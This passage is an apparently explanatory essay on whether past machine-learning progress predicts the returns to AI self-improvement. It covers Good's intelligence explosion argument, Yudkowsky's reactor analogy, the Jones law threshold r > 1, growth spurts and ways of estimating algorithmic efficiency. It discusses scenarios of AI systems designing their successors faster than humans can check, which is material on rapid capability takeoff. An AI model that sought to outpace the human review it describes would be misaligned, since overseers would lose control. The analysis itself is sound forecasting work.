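# How well historical machine learning progress predicts the returns to AI self-improvement

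## The question and the terms it needs

AI self-improvement means using AI systems to do the research that produces better ones. For most of the field's history, people did all of this research. They proposed a change to a model's design or training, tested it, and kept it if it worked. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) observes that leading AI companies increasingly talk about having an AI system design and build its successor, which they both hope and fear will make progress radically faster.

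If an AI system improves the design of its successor, the successor may find the next improvement faster or slower than its predecessor did. Being a better researcher should shorten its search, but the predecessor has already made the easiest improvement, which should lengthen it. If one improvement takes a year, the next of the same size might take six months or three years, and the idea of self-improvement alone doesn't determine which.

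Economists treat this as a question about returns to research, meaning how much further improvement a given increase in research produces. Forecasters estimate these returns mostly from history, by comparing how much AI models have improved with how much research went into improving them. But nearly all the researchers in that history were human, so the estimates may not apply to research done by AI.

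### Good's argument and the step it skips

The idea goes back to the statistician I. J. Good, who had worked with Alan Turing on early computer designs. Good (1959), in *Speculations on perceptrons and other automata*, wrote that people could put a good enough machine to work designing a better one, and that an "explosion" would clearly follow. Good (1962), in *The Social Implications of Artificial Intelligence*, sketched a route that began with building a machine with the latent intelligence of a small lizard. Spending many times as much would produce the equivalent of a human baby, and spending a few per cent more would produce the equivalent of the baby Newton. People would then educate this machine, teach it how it was built, and ask it for a larger and far more economical design. Good guessed 1978 as the date. In a footnote, Good defined "explosive" as far faster than any science has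 ever developed before, so the term describes speed and does not imply infinity. Good also considered whether machine intelligence might have a ceiling, and guessed that it did not.

The most widely quoted version came three years later, in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (Good, 1965). The paper defined such a machine as one that far surpasses every intellectual activity of any person, however clever. Since designing machines is an intellectual activity, Good argued, the ultraintelligent machine could design better machines than people can, and "there would then unquestionably be an 'intelligence explosion'".

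"Unquestionably" is too strong. If both premises are true, the machine designs better machines than people do, but the next machine need not be better by any particular amount or arrive any sooner. Suppose each gain is half the size of the one before. If the first gain is 10 points on some scale, all the later gains together add at most another 10, however many machines are built.

The philosopher David Chalmers later called the missing premise the proportionality thesis. It holds that an increase in intelligence always brings a proportionate increase in the capacity to design intelligent systems. Sceptics deny something like this. *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026) cites the AI researcher François Chollet for the objection that diminishing returns, or other basic constraints, would stop systems beyond human comprehension from emerging rapidly.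 Paul Allen, the co-founder of Microsoft, argued that the more science learns about intelligence, the harder the next step becomes, an effect he called the complexity brake. His evidence included patents per thousand people, which peaked between 1850 and 1900. This evidence is suggestive at best, because a patent count is a poor measure of what each patent was worth.

In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (2013), Eliezer Yudkowsky of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute turned the dispute into a question about quantities. He called the key issue "returns on cognitive reinvestment". An AI system, or the people running it, can use more computing power or better algorithms to get more thinking done, then use that thinking to improve algorithms and hardware further. The returns are how much more thinking those improvements make possible.

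Yudkowsky's illustration is the first nuclear reactor, a pile of uranium and graphite bricks in Chicago in 1942. The reaction grows by itself if *k*, the average number of new fissions that each fission sets off, is above one, and dies down if *k* is below one. In the Chicago pile, *k* reached 1.0006. The reaction doubled every two minutes, slowly enough to shut down by hand, because a small share of the neutrons emerged with a delay. If *k* had been 1.0006 without counting the delayed neutrons, the reaction would have doubled every tenth of a second. A process can therefore sustain its own growth and still run slowly, so whether AI progress feeds itself and how fast it goes are separate forecasts.

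With self-improving AI in place of uranium, Yudkowsky described three outcomes:

- In a *fizzle*, improvement grows only as the logarithm of the work put in. If a thousand units of work buy about 6.91 units of improvement (the natural logarithm of 1,000), reinvesting those raises the total to about 6.915, and later rounds add next to nothing.
- In a *combustion*, AI systems behave like the world economy, which has grown roughly exponentially for decades with smart people reinvesting what they produce. Growth picks up gradually as AI labour gets cheaper.
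- In an *explosion*, the AI system does what no human inventor could do with the profits of an invention: it buys itself a bigger and faster brain.

The reactor analogy is loose in one respect. The reaction in a pile with *k* above one grows exponentially, with a constant doubling time. AI software has improved in that way with a growing number of human researchers. People disagree about whether the doubling time would shrink once AI systems did the research.

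Yudkowsky drew on evidence from chess programs and human evolution, and believed that history already rules out most of the smooth curves that don't end in an intelligence explosion. His more lasting contribution is a method for comparing positions, in which each side writes its position as a curve relating investment to output and states which past observations would falsify it, to see which curves survive. He warned against extending a single historical trend chosen because it resembles one's favourite conclusion, and expected even a good model to answer only a handful of questions, mostly with a yes or a no.

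### What it means for AI software to improve

To draw such a curve for AI, someone has to put a number on improvement. That takes a few terms.

An AI model is a program whose behaviour depends on a very large set of adjustable numbers, and training adjusts those numbers using data. *Training compute* is the number of arithmetic operations that training uses, counted in FLOP (floating-point operations). More training compute generally produces a better model, and the improvement follows a regular pattern. To describe that pattern, researchers train models of several sizes, measure how each performs, and fit a curve called a *scaling law*, which relates error or capability to training compute, model size and the amount of data.

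The error is usually the model's error at predicting text, which isn't what users pay for. Nathan Lambert, in Interconnects' *Lossy self-improvement*, points out that scaling laws show this error continuing to fall but don't show that the fall has economic value. Researchers therefore also use *benchmarks*, which are fixed sets of tasks with a score. SWE-bench, for example, gives a model a real codebase and bug report, and checks whether the model's fix passes the project's own tests. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, by Marina Favaro and Jack Clark (2026), reports that models went from low single digits on SWE-bench to near the maximum in two years. Once models are near the maximum, their scores no longer separate a good model from a better one, which is one reason the research group Epoch AI merges many benchmarks into a single scale, the Epoch Capabilities Index.

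*Software efficiency* is the inverse of the training compute needed to reach a fixed level of capability. If a model trained with 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP scores 60 per cent on a benchmark, and a new training method reaches the same score with 1 × 10²⁴ FLOP, software efficiency has tripled. Better algorithms and better data both raise it. Economists write it as *A*, and many papers call its growth "algorithmic progress".

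The researcher can use the gain to save money, or can train with the original 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP using the new method. In the second case, the model should perform as well as one trained the old way with 9 × 10²⁴ FLOP. That larger figure is the *effective compute*, which is training compute multiplied by software efficiency, with the old method's efficiency set at one. We need the scaling law to work out what score the better model gets.

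*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites an earlier estimate that the compute needed to reach a given capability in pretraining, the long first phase of training, falls to about a third each year. It also reports that algorithmic progress between 2019 and 2026 cut the training needed to match the text-prediction error of GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 language model, by a factor of 700, or roughly 2.5 per year.

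Both figures depend on the capability level held fixed. A method that cuts compute to a third for a small model may cut it to a tenth for a large one, or have no effect. So a claim that software efficiency tripled always means that it tripled at a particular score.

### Four claims under one name

Writers have used "recursive self-improvement" to mean so many things that economists working on the subject have begun to avoid the term. In *Definitions of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham (2026) collects vocabulary from more than two dozen publications and finds that most terms appear only once, though "recursive self-improvement" appears more than once. According to *Self-Reference in Large Language Models* (2026), Yudkowsky originally used it to mean an improvement in a system's capacity to improve, as opposed to its performance at some task. The term now covers at least four claims,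 and evidence for one is often weak evidence for the others.

The mildest claim is that there is *some feedback* from AI to AI research. Cunningham and colleagues note that most technologies arguably feed back into their own improvement; engineers have long used computers to design computers. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) uses "recursive self-improvement" for AI that helps speed up AI research. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, lists Andrej Karpathy and Elon Musk in a research note among others who use the phrase this way. By this definition, recursive self-improvement has already happened. Anthropic reports that by May 2026 its model Claude was writing more than 80 per cent of the code the company merged into its codebase.

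*Full automation* is a much stronger claim. Favaro and Clark reserve "recursive self-improvement" for an AI system that can design and develop its own successor with complete autonomy, and write that "we are not there yet". In his newsletter the same month, Clark allowed for both a "maximalist" version like that one and a "prosaic" version in which the labs get a compounding boost to their productivity.

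Full automation of AI research does not determine how fast the research goes. The forecaster Ajeya Cotra distinguishes the point when machines can barely keep a sector running without people from the later point when removing the people would raise its productivity. An AI company that removed its people at the earlier point could slow its research.

*Self-sustaining acceleration* means that AI progress would keep speeding up even if outside inputs, such as human researchers and chips, stopped growing. If a company doubles its staff and chips every year and its models improve faster, the speedup may come entirely from the added staff and chips.

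Full automation doesn't guarantee acceleration, because improvements may get harder to find faster than the AI researchers get better at finding them. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) takes automation as its starting point and separately examines whether feedback overcomes diminishing returns. Acceleration doesn't strictly require full automation either. In the models of Cunningham and colleagues, it can happen with human researchers still involved if AI raises the rate of discovery steeply enough. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) likewise defines the threshold for acceleration by a property of the whole research system, not by a level of intelligence.

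An acceleration can also stop. *What Improves, Who Drives It* (2026) notes that a larger gain in one generation need not shorten the next, and that checking results may take more effort over time. Lambert's definition of recursive self-improvement requires a closed, self-amplifying loop that never loses efficiency. Lambert expects friction to break this loop and proposes calling what remains "lossy self-improvement".

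An *intelligence explosion*, in the strict sense used by Cunningham and colleagues, is stronger still, because it requires capability to go to infinity in finite time. If each doubling of capability takes half as long as the last, starting at 12 months, then 6, then 3, the times add up to 24 months, so infinitely many doublings fit into two years. If the *n*th doubling instead takes 12/*n* months, the doublings take 12 months, then 6, then 4, then 3. Progress still speeds up without limit, but the times have no finite sum, so capability is finite on every date. The economists Philippe Aghion, Benjamin Jones and Charles Jones call this second pattern a Type I growth explosion and the first a Type II.

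No physical machine can become infinitely capable, so a Type II result means that the equation must fail before the date it gives, though very fast progress may come first. Good's intelligence explosion doesn't require either type. Research "far faster" than any before it would be enough, and a temporary acceleration could produce that.

### From past models to future returns

Nobody has a record of research by AI systems more capable than people, so forecasters borrow one. Epoch AI's *parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* sets out the usual reasoning. Once AI can do all of AI research, better algorithms let a company run more AI researchers on the same chips, and those researchers find better algorithms. To learn whether this loop gathers speed, check whether the quality of algorithms has historically grown faster than the research inputs that produced it.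 Spelled out, the inference goes like this:

1. **Past models give efficiency gains.** Take models from different years, find out how much compute each used and how well each performed, and work out how much less compute the later ones needed for the same performance.
2. **Gains divided by effort give returns.** *Research effort* is the combined input to AI research: people, AI labour and *experimental compute*, the computing power that goes on trial runs and tests instead of the final training of a released model. The returns to research, *r*, are the growth rate of software efficiency divided by the growth rate of research effort, when both grow steadily. If efficiency doubles three times while effort doubles twice, *r* is 1.5.
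3. **The returns carry over to AI researchers.** Assume that AI labour buys improvement on the same terms as human labour did, and ask what happens when better software itself supplies more of that labour. In the simplest model the dividing line is *r* = 1, with the loop speeding up above it and fading below it.

Errors in measuring efficiency or effort carry through to the forecast. If efficiency is really growing twice as fast as estimated, measured on a logarithmic scale, then *r* doubles too, and a forecast of fading progress can become one of acceleration. Effort is no easier to measure. Cunningham and colleagues compute its growth by weighting each input's growth by its share of spending, but they found no data for one input, the computing power that labs use to run AI models as researchers.

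More and better data could fix much of that. The third step rests on an assumption that Cunningham and colleagues openly make. To forecast the progress of AI researchers from historical figures on human researchers, they combine people, AI labour and experimental compute into a single quantity of effort, as though each input acted on the existing stock of ideas in the same way. They write that how these inputs really combine depends on "the returns to intelligence" and on how humans and AI systems differ, both of which they say are poorly understood. They hope to get around this problem by directly measuring how much research speeds up when models improve. The older record doesn't contain that measurement. As Yudkowsky pointed out, essentially the same kind of human brain produced every technology in known history, so the past shows what happens when researchers become more numerous and better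 equipped, but includes no case of researchers themselves becoming much smarter.

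## When improvement feeds itself: the threshold for returns

Physicists can calculate *k*, the average number of new fissions each fission causes, before they finish building a reactor. Enrico Fermi worked out that the Chicago pile would pass *k* = 1 between its 56th and 57th layers of uranium. As Yudkowsky points out, Fermi already understood neutrons and uranium atoms. Nobody understands AI research that well, so researchers have to estimate *k* for self-improving AI from data.

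In the simplest model, one round of AI research adds 10 points to some scale of ability, and each point gained lets the next round add *k* points. If *k* is 0.8, the rounds add 10, 8, 6.4 and so on, and the total gain never reaches 50. If *k* is 1, every round adds 10. If *k* is 1.2, the rounds add 10, 12, 14.4 and so on, and the gains keep growing. The model assumes that a single number can describe ability and that *k* is the same at every level. Yudkowsky used a nuclear reactor only as a simple process to start from, and wrote in a footnote that he intended no argument by analogy.

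### The argument from scaling laws

A 2022 post on the forum LessWrong, *Evidence on recursive self-improvement from current ML*, proposed estimating *k* from machine learning itself. The known scaling laws were all power laws, in which each further cut in error takes more compute than the last. If error falls with the tenth root of compute, for example, each halving of error multiplies the compute needed by 1,024. The post inferred that *k* is below one, which would make a rapid takeoff from scaling alone unlikely. It also noted that the exponents barely change over many orders of magnitude. If the same were true of self-improvement, researchers could estimate *k* on small, safe models and extrapolate to dangerous ones.

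The inference doesn't work because a scaling law relates compute to error, whereas *k* relates one round's gain in research ability to the next round's. To get *k* from the curve, we would also need to know how much research a model can do at each level of error, which the curve doesn't show. The post raises a similar point when it gives its main uncertainty as how far a lower error helps a system get access to more compute.

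A small drop in a model's error rate can greatly increase the length of the tasks it can finish. Suppose a task has *n* steps, a model gets each step right with probability *p*, and one mistake ruins the task. The model then finishes with probability *pⁿ*, so the longest task it can finish in half of its attempts has ln 0.5 / ln *p* steps. That is about 69 steps at 99 per cent accuracy, 138 at 99.5 per cent, and 693 at 99.9 per cent, which is ten times as many as at 99 per cent.

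*The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025) calculates the per-step accuracy a model needs for its task length to keep doubling. A one-step task requires 50 per cent, and successive doublings require 71, 84, 92 and 96 per cent. The accuracy gains shrink each time, while the task length grows exponentially. Real models don't follow this calculation exactly, because their accuracy changes over a long task and they sometimes correct their own mistakes.

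Growth in task length doesn't show that *k* is above one either. *Two AI Metrics Diverged* (2026) explains that task length grows roughly in proportion to the inverse of the error per step. If that error falls with the tenth root of compute, doubling the task length still takes 1,024 times as much compute. Task length has risen exponentially because compute has too. To find *k*, we would have to know how much a doubling of task length helps a research team, and it could help very little or a lot. A model that can complete half of an experiment unaided may save its users no time, while one that can complete the whole experiment may replace a researcher.

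A scaling law also describes how error changes as training compute grows and the method stays the same, whereas a self-improving AI system would change the method. A method that needs only a thousandth of the compute to reach each level of error shifts the whole curve, however flat it is.

Another difficulty is that *k* depends on the units. Chess programs have improved roughly linearly in Elo, the standard rating for chess players, which looks like *k* = 1. But *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* points out that Elo is the logarithm of a more basic measure of strength, in which the ratio of two players' strengths gives the odds of one beating the other. On that measure, the same programs have improved exponentially, with each gain larger than the one before, so *k* was above one. People can therefore disagree about whether AI has *k* above or below one because they are using different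 scales.

### The Jones law

Software efficiency has a natural unit because it is measured by counting operations. We can therefore ask whether each doubling takes more or less time than the last.

The standard equation for this comes from the economist Charles Jones, who proposed it in 1995 for the growth of ideas in a whole economy. Epoch AI's *Do the Returns to Software R&D Point Towards a Singularity?* applies it to software:

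(1/*A*) · d*A*/d*t* = *θ* · *A*^(−*β*) · *I*^*λ*

The left side is the growth rate of software efficiency, *A*. On the right side:

- *I* is research effort.
- *λ* measures how much faster research goes when effort rises. If *λ* is 1, doubling the effort doubles the growth rate. If *λ* is 0.5, doubling the effort raises it by only 41 per cent, because researchers duplicate each other's work and spend time coordinating.
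- *β* measures how much harder improvements get as software improves. If *β* is 0.4, each doubling of efficiency cuts the growth rate by 24 per cent unless effort rises.
- *θ* is a constant that sets the overall pace. It has no effect on whether growth speeds up or slows down.

If *β* is 0.4 and a research team of fixed size takes 8 months to double efficiency the first time, the second doubling takes 10.6 months and the third 13.9. Progress slows because the team has already found the easier improvements, even though its ability hasn't changed. Cunningham and colleagues note that industries from agriculture to semiconductors show the same pattern, needing more and more research to keep growing steadily.

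To keep the growth rate constant, *I*^*λ* must rise by the same factor that *A*^(−*β*) falls. Each doubling of efficiency therefore requires research effort to grow by a factor of 2^(*β*/*λ*), which is 1.74 when *λ* is 0.5 and *β* is 0.4. With the same values, each doubling of effort supports *λ*/*β* = 1.25 doublings of efficiency. This ratio is *r*, the returns to research, so forecasters can estimate it by dividing the growth of efficiency by the growth of effort.

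Now suppose that AI systems do all the research, on a fixed stock of chips. If software becomes twice as efficient, the same chips can run twice as many AI researchers. Research effort is then proportional to efficiency, *I* = *c* · *A*, where *c* depends on the number of chips. Putting this into the Jones law gives:

(1/*A*) · d*A*/d*t* = *θ* · *c*^*λ* · *A*^(*λ* − *β*)

If *λ* is larger than *β*, or equivalently if *r* is above one, the exponent is positive and the growth rate rises as software improves. In the example, keeping the same pace after efficiency doubles takes 1.74 times as much effort, but the better software supplies twice as much, so the next doubling comes sooner. With *β* at 0.6, keeping the same pace would take 2.3 times as much effort. The software would still supply only twice as much, so progress would slow.

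Forecasters usually measure software efficiency by the compute needed to *train* a model, but the number of AI researchers a company can run depends on the compute needed to *operate* one. Epoch AI warns that some of the historical series behind its own estimates measure efficiency in training or in the use of data, so *r* = 1 isn't exactly the dividing line for them. The equation also assumes that research consists entirely of thinking. If experiments need a lot of compute however good the software gets, this simple model exaggerates the acceleration. It could also understate the acceleration, because it assumes that nobody buys more chips.

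### Crossing the threshold slowly

The table follows the equation forward for four values of *β*, with *λ* at 0.5 and a first doubling that takes 8 months.

| *β* | *r* | Effort needed to keep the pace after a doubling | Length of the tenth doubling | Time for the first ten doublings | Time for all doublings |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 2 | 1.4 times | 1.7 months | 3.4 years | 4.2 years |
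| 0.4 | 1.25 | 1.7 times | 4.3 months | 5 years | 10 years |
| 0.5 | 1 | 2 times | 8 months | 6.7 years | no limit |
| 0.6 | 0.83 | 2.3 times | 14.9 months | 9.3 years | no limit |

With *r* at 1.25, each doubling takes about 7 per cent less time than the one before (8 months, 7.5, 7.0 and so on). The times add up to about 10 years, at which point the equation gives infinite efficiency. With *r* at 2, each doubling takes 16 per cent less time and the total is about 4 years. With *r* at 0.83, each doubling takes about 7 per cent longer, so efficiency keeps growing, but at a falling rate.

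For the first two years, it would be hard to tell which side of the threshold the process was on. Three doublings take 22 months if *r* is 1.25 and 26 months if *r* is 0.83. Ordinary errors in measuring efficiency could easily hide a difference of under four months.

*r* alone does not determine the speed either. If *λ* is 0.25 and *β* is 0.2, *r* is still 1.25, but each doubling takes only about 3 per cent less time than the last, and the total time is almost 20 years instead of 10. Two forecasters who agree that *r* is 1.25 and that progress will accelerate could therefore disagree by a decade about when it becomes dramatic. They would be disagreeing about *λ*, which is harder to estimate than *r* because a long period of steady growth reveals only the ratio of *λ* to *β*.

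An older model shows how much the difficulty of research matters. In 1985 the computer scientist Ray Solomonoff imagined AI researchers who took over the work of doubling computer speeds. Each doubling would make the researchers twice as fast and so halve the time to the next, and speeds would reach infinity by a fixed date. In the terms of the Jones law, his model assumes that doubling research effort doubles the rate of progress (*λ* is 1) and that ideas never get harder to find (*β* is 0). Chipmaking hasn't worked like that, since it has needed more and more researchers to keep up its pace.

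The infinities in these models also depend on treating research as continuous. In practice, an AI company has to design and train a model before the model can help with research. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* calls the length of this cycle the generation time, and proves that capability can become infinite by some date only if the generation time shrinks towards zero. Suppose that every generation takes six months and adds the square of the current capability. Starting from 1, capability goes to 2, then 6, 42, 1,806 and about 3.3 million. This growth is much faster than exponential, but capability is still finite on every date, because only a finite number of six-month generations fit before it.

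According to the paper, true infinities are very hard to reach because training and testing a model will probably always take some time. In the alternative it describes as plausible, progress speeds up while AI shortens the generations from human speed towards machine speed, continues for a while as a faster exponential, and then levels off. A value of *r* above one is therefore a reason to expect the next few doublings to come faster, but the ten-year date in the table is much less trustworthy.

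### The general condition

In the examples so far, doubling software efficiency has always doubled research effort. That requires AI to do all of the research, and it counts better software only as more copies of the same researcher. Cunningham and colleagues relax both assumptions. In their model, AI progress sustains its own acceleration if the product of three quantities is above one:

returns to research × response of research effort to AI capability × response of AI capability to software efficiency > 1

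The returns to research are *r*, as before, and the two responses are elasticities. Suppose a 1 per cent rise in software efficiency raises capability by 2 per cent, and a 1 per cent rise in capability raises research effort by 0.3 per cent. Then a 1 per cent rise in efficiency raises effort by 0.6 per cent. If *r* is 1.25, the product is 1.25 × 0.6 = 0.75, which is below one, so progress fades even though *r* is above one.

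Under the Jones law, if effort is proportional to *A*^*m* instead of *A*, the growth rate is proportional to *A*^(*λm* − *β*), so it rises with efficiency when *r* × *m* is above one. The exponent *m* is the product of the two responses, which is 0.6 in the example. For the growth rate to rise, *m* has to be above 0.8 if *r* is 1.25, and above 1.2 if *r* is 0.83.

There are good reasons why *m* might be small. Cunningham and colleagues show that if a company spends its research budget efficiently, a 1 per cent increase in any input raises research effort by 1 per cent multiplied by that input's share of the budget. If running AI researchers takes 30 per cent of the budget, doubling their number raises total effort by only about 23 per cent. If doubling software efficiency did nothing except double the number of AI researchers, *m* would be 0.3, and *r* would have to be above 3.3 for progress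 to accelerate.

But *m* could also be above one. Better software can make each AI researcher smarter as well as cheaper to run, and a smarter researcher may be worth more than several ordinary ones. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* notes that the simple model describes a "labour explosion" more than an explosion of intelligence, and so gives something like a lower bound. We can't learn from the human record how far *m* rises with intelligence.

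The three-term condition also shows the mistake in the 2022 post's argument from scaling laws, which took *k* only from the response of capability to software efficiency. The size of each response depends on how we measure capability, but their product doesn't. If we measure capability by prediction error, it responds weakly to software efficiency because error falls slowly. Research effort then responds strongly to each small fall in error, which offsets the weak response.

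Cunningham and colleagues' rough calibration puts current AI research below the threshold, though apparently moving towards it.

*Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* reaches almost the same condition by comparing a small gain in AI research ability with the gain it produces in the next development cycle. The ratio of the second gain to the first corresponds to *k*, and the paper gives it as *χa*/*σ*. Here *a* is how strongly better AI would raise research productivity if none of the benefit were lost, *χ* is the fraction of that benefit that remains after testing, integration and training, and *σ* is how quickly research gets harder. If we measure capability as the logarithm of software efficiency and apply the Jones law, *σ* equals *β*, and the ratio equals the three-term product.

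The useful addition is *χ*, the fraction of AI-proposed improvements that people have time to check and use. An AI system might propose improvements good enough to give a ratio of 1.5, but if people can check and use only 60 per cent of them, the ratio drops to 0.9 and progress no longer accelerates. A company could measure this fraction directly by tracking what happens to AI-written proposals.

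The paper also models the delay before an improvement helps with the next one. With a ratio of 1.5 and a delay of six months, a small gain can grow by at most a factor of 1.5 every six months, no matter how many people and chips the company adds. They speed up research but don't change the ratio.

The variant is less useful for forecasting, because nobody has measured *a*, *χ* or *σ*, and the paper's values only illustrate different cases. In one case, feedback cuts the time to reach a fixed level of capability from 24 years to about 21 even though the ratio stays below one throughout, so AI can shorten timelines without crossing the threshold. In another, three laboratories each have a ratio below one, but they share improvements so freely that the group's ratio is above one, which an estimate of *r* from a single company's records would not show.

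Better AI also brings in revenue or investment, which pays for more chips and data, which produce better AI. When Cunningham and colleagues include this economic feedback, it adds to the feedback through software. If the software loop contributes 0.7 and the economic loops contribute 0.4, the total is 1.1, and progress accelerates although it would have faded with software alone. They expect the larger economic loops to work more slowly, which is consistent with companies having to build data centres before they can use them. AI progress overall could therefore accelerate even if software can't sustain an acceleration by itself.

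### Temporary spurts

All of this treats the elasticities as constants, but they probably aren't, and a process that is above the threshold this year may fall below it later.

AI will help with some parts of AI research more than others. Suppose that training a model requires two processes, each using 50 units of compute, and that AI can improve only one of them. If AI cuts the compute for that process to a tenth, the total falls from 100 units to 55, and overall efficiency rises by 82 per cent. A second tenfold cut lowers the total only to 50.5, a gain of 9 per cent, because the other process now uses almost all of the compute. Cunningham and colleagues call this a growth spurt, in which progress accelerates on the parts that AI can improve and stalls on the rest, unless AI learns to improve those as well.

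Some parts of AI development also have a limit on how much they can improve. If a piece of software uses 50 per cent of a chip's capacity, the best possible improvement doubles its speed. Other parts have improved by several orders of magnitude and may still improve much further.

Cunningham and colleagues expect AI to help most where testing an idea takes little time and compute. An engineer can test in minutes whether a change makes a trained model run faster, but testing a new architecture requires training a model with it. If they are right, the early acceleration could be concentrated in work such as speeding up existing models, where at least some of the limits on improvement are low. A burst of progress there would be little evidence of what happens once the easily tested improvements run out.

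A spurt can still matter. In one of the illustrative cases in *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*, the ratio rises a little above one and drops back well before AI reaches the fixed capability level. AI still reaches that level in about 13 years instead of 24, because it keeps the gains made during the spurt. A new architecture or training method could also make further improvements possible, so there might be several spurts with slower periods between them.

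The elasticities can rise as well as fall. Cunningham and colleagues observe that the step from GPT-4 to GPT-5 raised research productivity much more than the step from GPT-1 to GPT-2, because the early models were almost no help with research. A value estimated over several years could therefore be too low for the latest models. In a research note for METR (2026), two of these researchers review the bottlenecks that could cause an acceleration to fade, including data, computing power and experiments. They don't find overwhelming evidence for any of these bottlenecks, and they say they can't rule out an extended and rapid acceleration.

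More measurements would help, but *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* shows that no set of measurements over a limited range can establish whether growth will become explosive unless we assume a particular form for the growth equation. An elasticity above one is evidence of acceleration at the capability levels where it was measured, but the elasticity may differ at higher levels.

### Narrow and broad acceleration

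The feedback loop requires AI systems to get better only at AI research. Cunningham and colleagues therefore separate *narrow* capability, which helps improve AI software, from *broad* capability, which produces economic output. If narrow capability responds strongly enough to software efficiency, efficiency can accelerate while broad capability grows slowly.

Suppose that *r* is 1.25 and the other conditions of the simple model hold, so the first three doublings of software efficiency take 8, 7.5 and 7 months. Each doubling adds 10 points on a test of machine-learning engineering, so progress on that test speeds up from 1.25 points a month to 1.4. On a test of running a small business, the three doublings add 8, 4 and 2 points, so progress slows from 1 point a month to 0.3. Someone who followed only the engineering test would report a self-sustaining acceleration, while someone who followed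 only the business test would see AI progress slowing.

Broad capability can also accelerate only if the feedback loop is strong enough to make up for any decline in what each doubling adds. Such a decline is quite plausible, because much recent progress has come from reinforcement learning on tasks whose answers a computer can check, such as programming and mathematics. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* argues that even unlimited compute might not produce excellent performance in areas with no clean way to score results. Business strategy is probably one of them. Data may be another limit, if the relevant knowledge was never written down.

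A narrow measure can go to infinity without anything very remarkable happening. If an AI system stops making mistakes on a fixed set of tasks, its average time between failures becomes infinite, but it may still be slow to learn anything new or unable to do a harder task of the same kind. The paper gives this as a reason to doubt that METR's time horizon, a measure of the length of tasks that AI can complete, is the right quantity for detecting an intelligence explosion.

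Cunningham and colleagues think a narrow acceleration is more likely in the near term than a broad one, with fast progress in software, games and mathematics and slower progress in messier fields. But they don't expect the two kinds of capability to stay entirely separate. AI systems that are good only at optimising benchmark scores might discover a way for models to learn from very few examples and keep learning while in use, which would also help with messier work such as running a business.

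## How efficiency gains are measured from past models and benchmarks

Forecasters can't directly observe how fast software efficiency has grown, because AI companies improve their methods and increase their training compute at the same time, and both make new models better. Researchers have two main ways to separate these effects. They can compare models that reached the same score with different amounts of compute, or they can fit an equation to many models and attribute to software the improvement that compute doesn't explain.

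### Tracking the least compute that reaches a score

The simpler method has three steps:

1. Choose a benchmark score and find the first model that reached it.
2. Go through the later models that reached the same score, and keep each one that used less training compute than every model before it.
3. Plot the compute of these record-setters against their release dates on a logarithmic scale and fit a straight line. The slope gives the yearly fall in compute, which is the yearly growth of software efficiency at that score.

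Suppose the first model to reach a given benchmark score used 8 × 10²⁴ FLOP, and the lowest compute used to reach that score fell to 2 × 10²⁴ FLOP a year later and 5 × 10²³ a year after that. In that case, software efficiency grew fourfold a year.

In 2020 Danny Hernandez and Tom Brown applied this idea to image recognition. Their fixed score was the accuracy of AlexNet, the best image classifier of 2012. According to *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024), Hernandez and Brown re-implemented popular open-source models and found that by 2019 a classifier could match AlexNet with 44 times less training compute, a gain of about 1.7-fold a year. They also found that a 2017 translation model matched one from 2014 with 61 times less compute, or almost fourfold a year, so the rate varied a good deal with the task.

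This method assumes very little, but it measures how quickly others catch up with a level already reached. Scher (2025), in *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, distinguishes this catch-up progress from frontier progress, which is the gain that better software brings to the best models at a given amount of compute. Catching up can be faster because rivals know that the level is possible and can sometimes train on the first model's answers. The feedback loop in AI research depends on frontier progress, which is harder to measure because it requires knowing how well old methods would have done with far more compute than anyone gave them, such as a 2012 design trained with the compute available in 2023.

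### Fitting an equation with a date in it

The second method tries to fill that gap with a scaling law. Ho and colleagues began with a standard one for language models, which in simplified form is:

error = *a*/*N*^*p* + *b*/*D*^*q*

*N* is the number of parameters (adjustable numbers) in the model, *D* is the amount of training text, and *a*, *b*, *p* and *q* are constants that the researchers estimate from data. The full law also has a constant for error that no model could remove. The researchers left it out of their main version because they couldn't estimate it reliably from their data and it hardly affected the result.

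Researchers have modeled software progress by replacing a model's parameter count, *N*, with *N* · *e*^(*gt*) and the amount of text it was trained on, *D*, with *D* · *e*^(*ht*), where *t* is the number of years since a starting date. A model from a later year thus behaves as though it were bigger and trained on more text than it really was. Training compute is roughly 6 × *N* × *D*, so the two growth rates add up, and software efficiency grows at the rate *g* + *h*. If *g* were 0.3 and *h* were 0.7, the sum would be 1, and efficiency would multiply by *e*, about 2.7, each year.

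"Algorithmic Progress in Language Models" collected over 400 language models from 2012 to 2023, of which about 231 came with enough information to use. It measured each model's error at predicting text from Wikipedia or from the Penn Treebank, an older collection. It then fitted around 90 versions of an equation for this error and tested each by how well it predicted models left out of the fit. In the preferred version, the compute needed to reach a given error halved every 8.4 months, with a 95 per cent interval of 4.5 to 14.3 months. This means software efficiency grew 2.7-fold a year, with an interval of 1.8 to 6.3.

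Ho and colleagues also estimated how much of the improvement came from software. For pairs of models, they calculated how much each factor reduced the error, averaging over the different orders in which the factors could be added. Bigger models and more data accounted for 60 to 95 per cent of the gains, and better algorithms for the other 5 to 40 per cent. The share due to algorithms was largest for early models, falling from about 41 per cent between a 2012 network and a 2016 one to 7 per cent between a 2018 model and GPT-3. Ho and colleagues found no clear slowdown in software progress, and think the share most likely fell because companies were increasing compute even faster.

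Extending the halving time over 2014 to 2023 implies that software efficiency grew by a factor of 22,000, while training compute grew about a million-fold. But no comparison between models in the data shows a gain as large as 10,000-fold. The 22,000 figure rests on the assumptions that software improved at a steady rate and that the improvements helped small and large models equally. The second assumption is doubtful for several important innovations.

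### Putting many benchmarks on one scale

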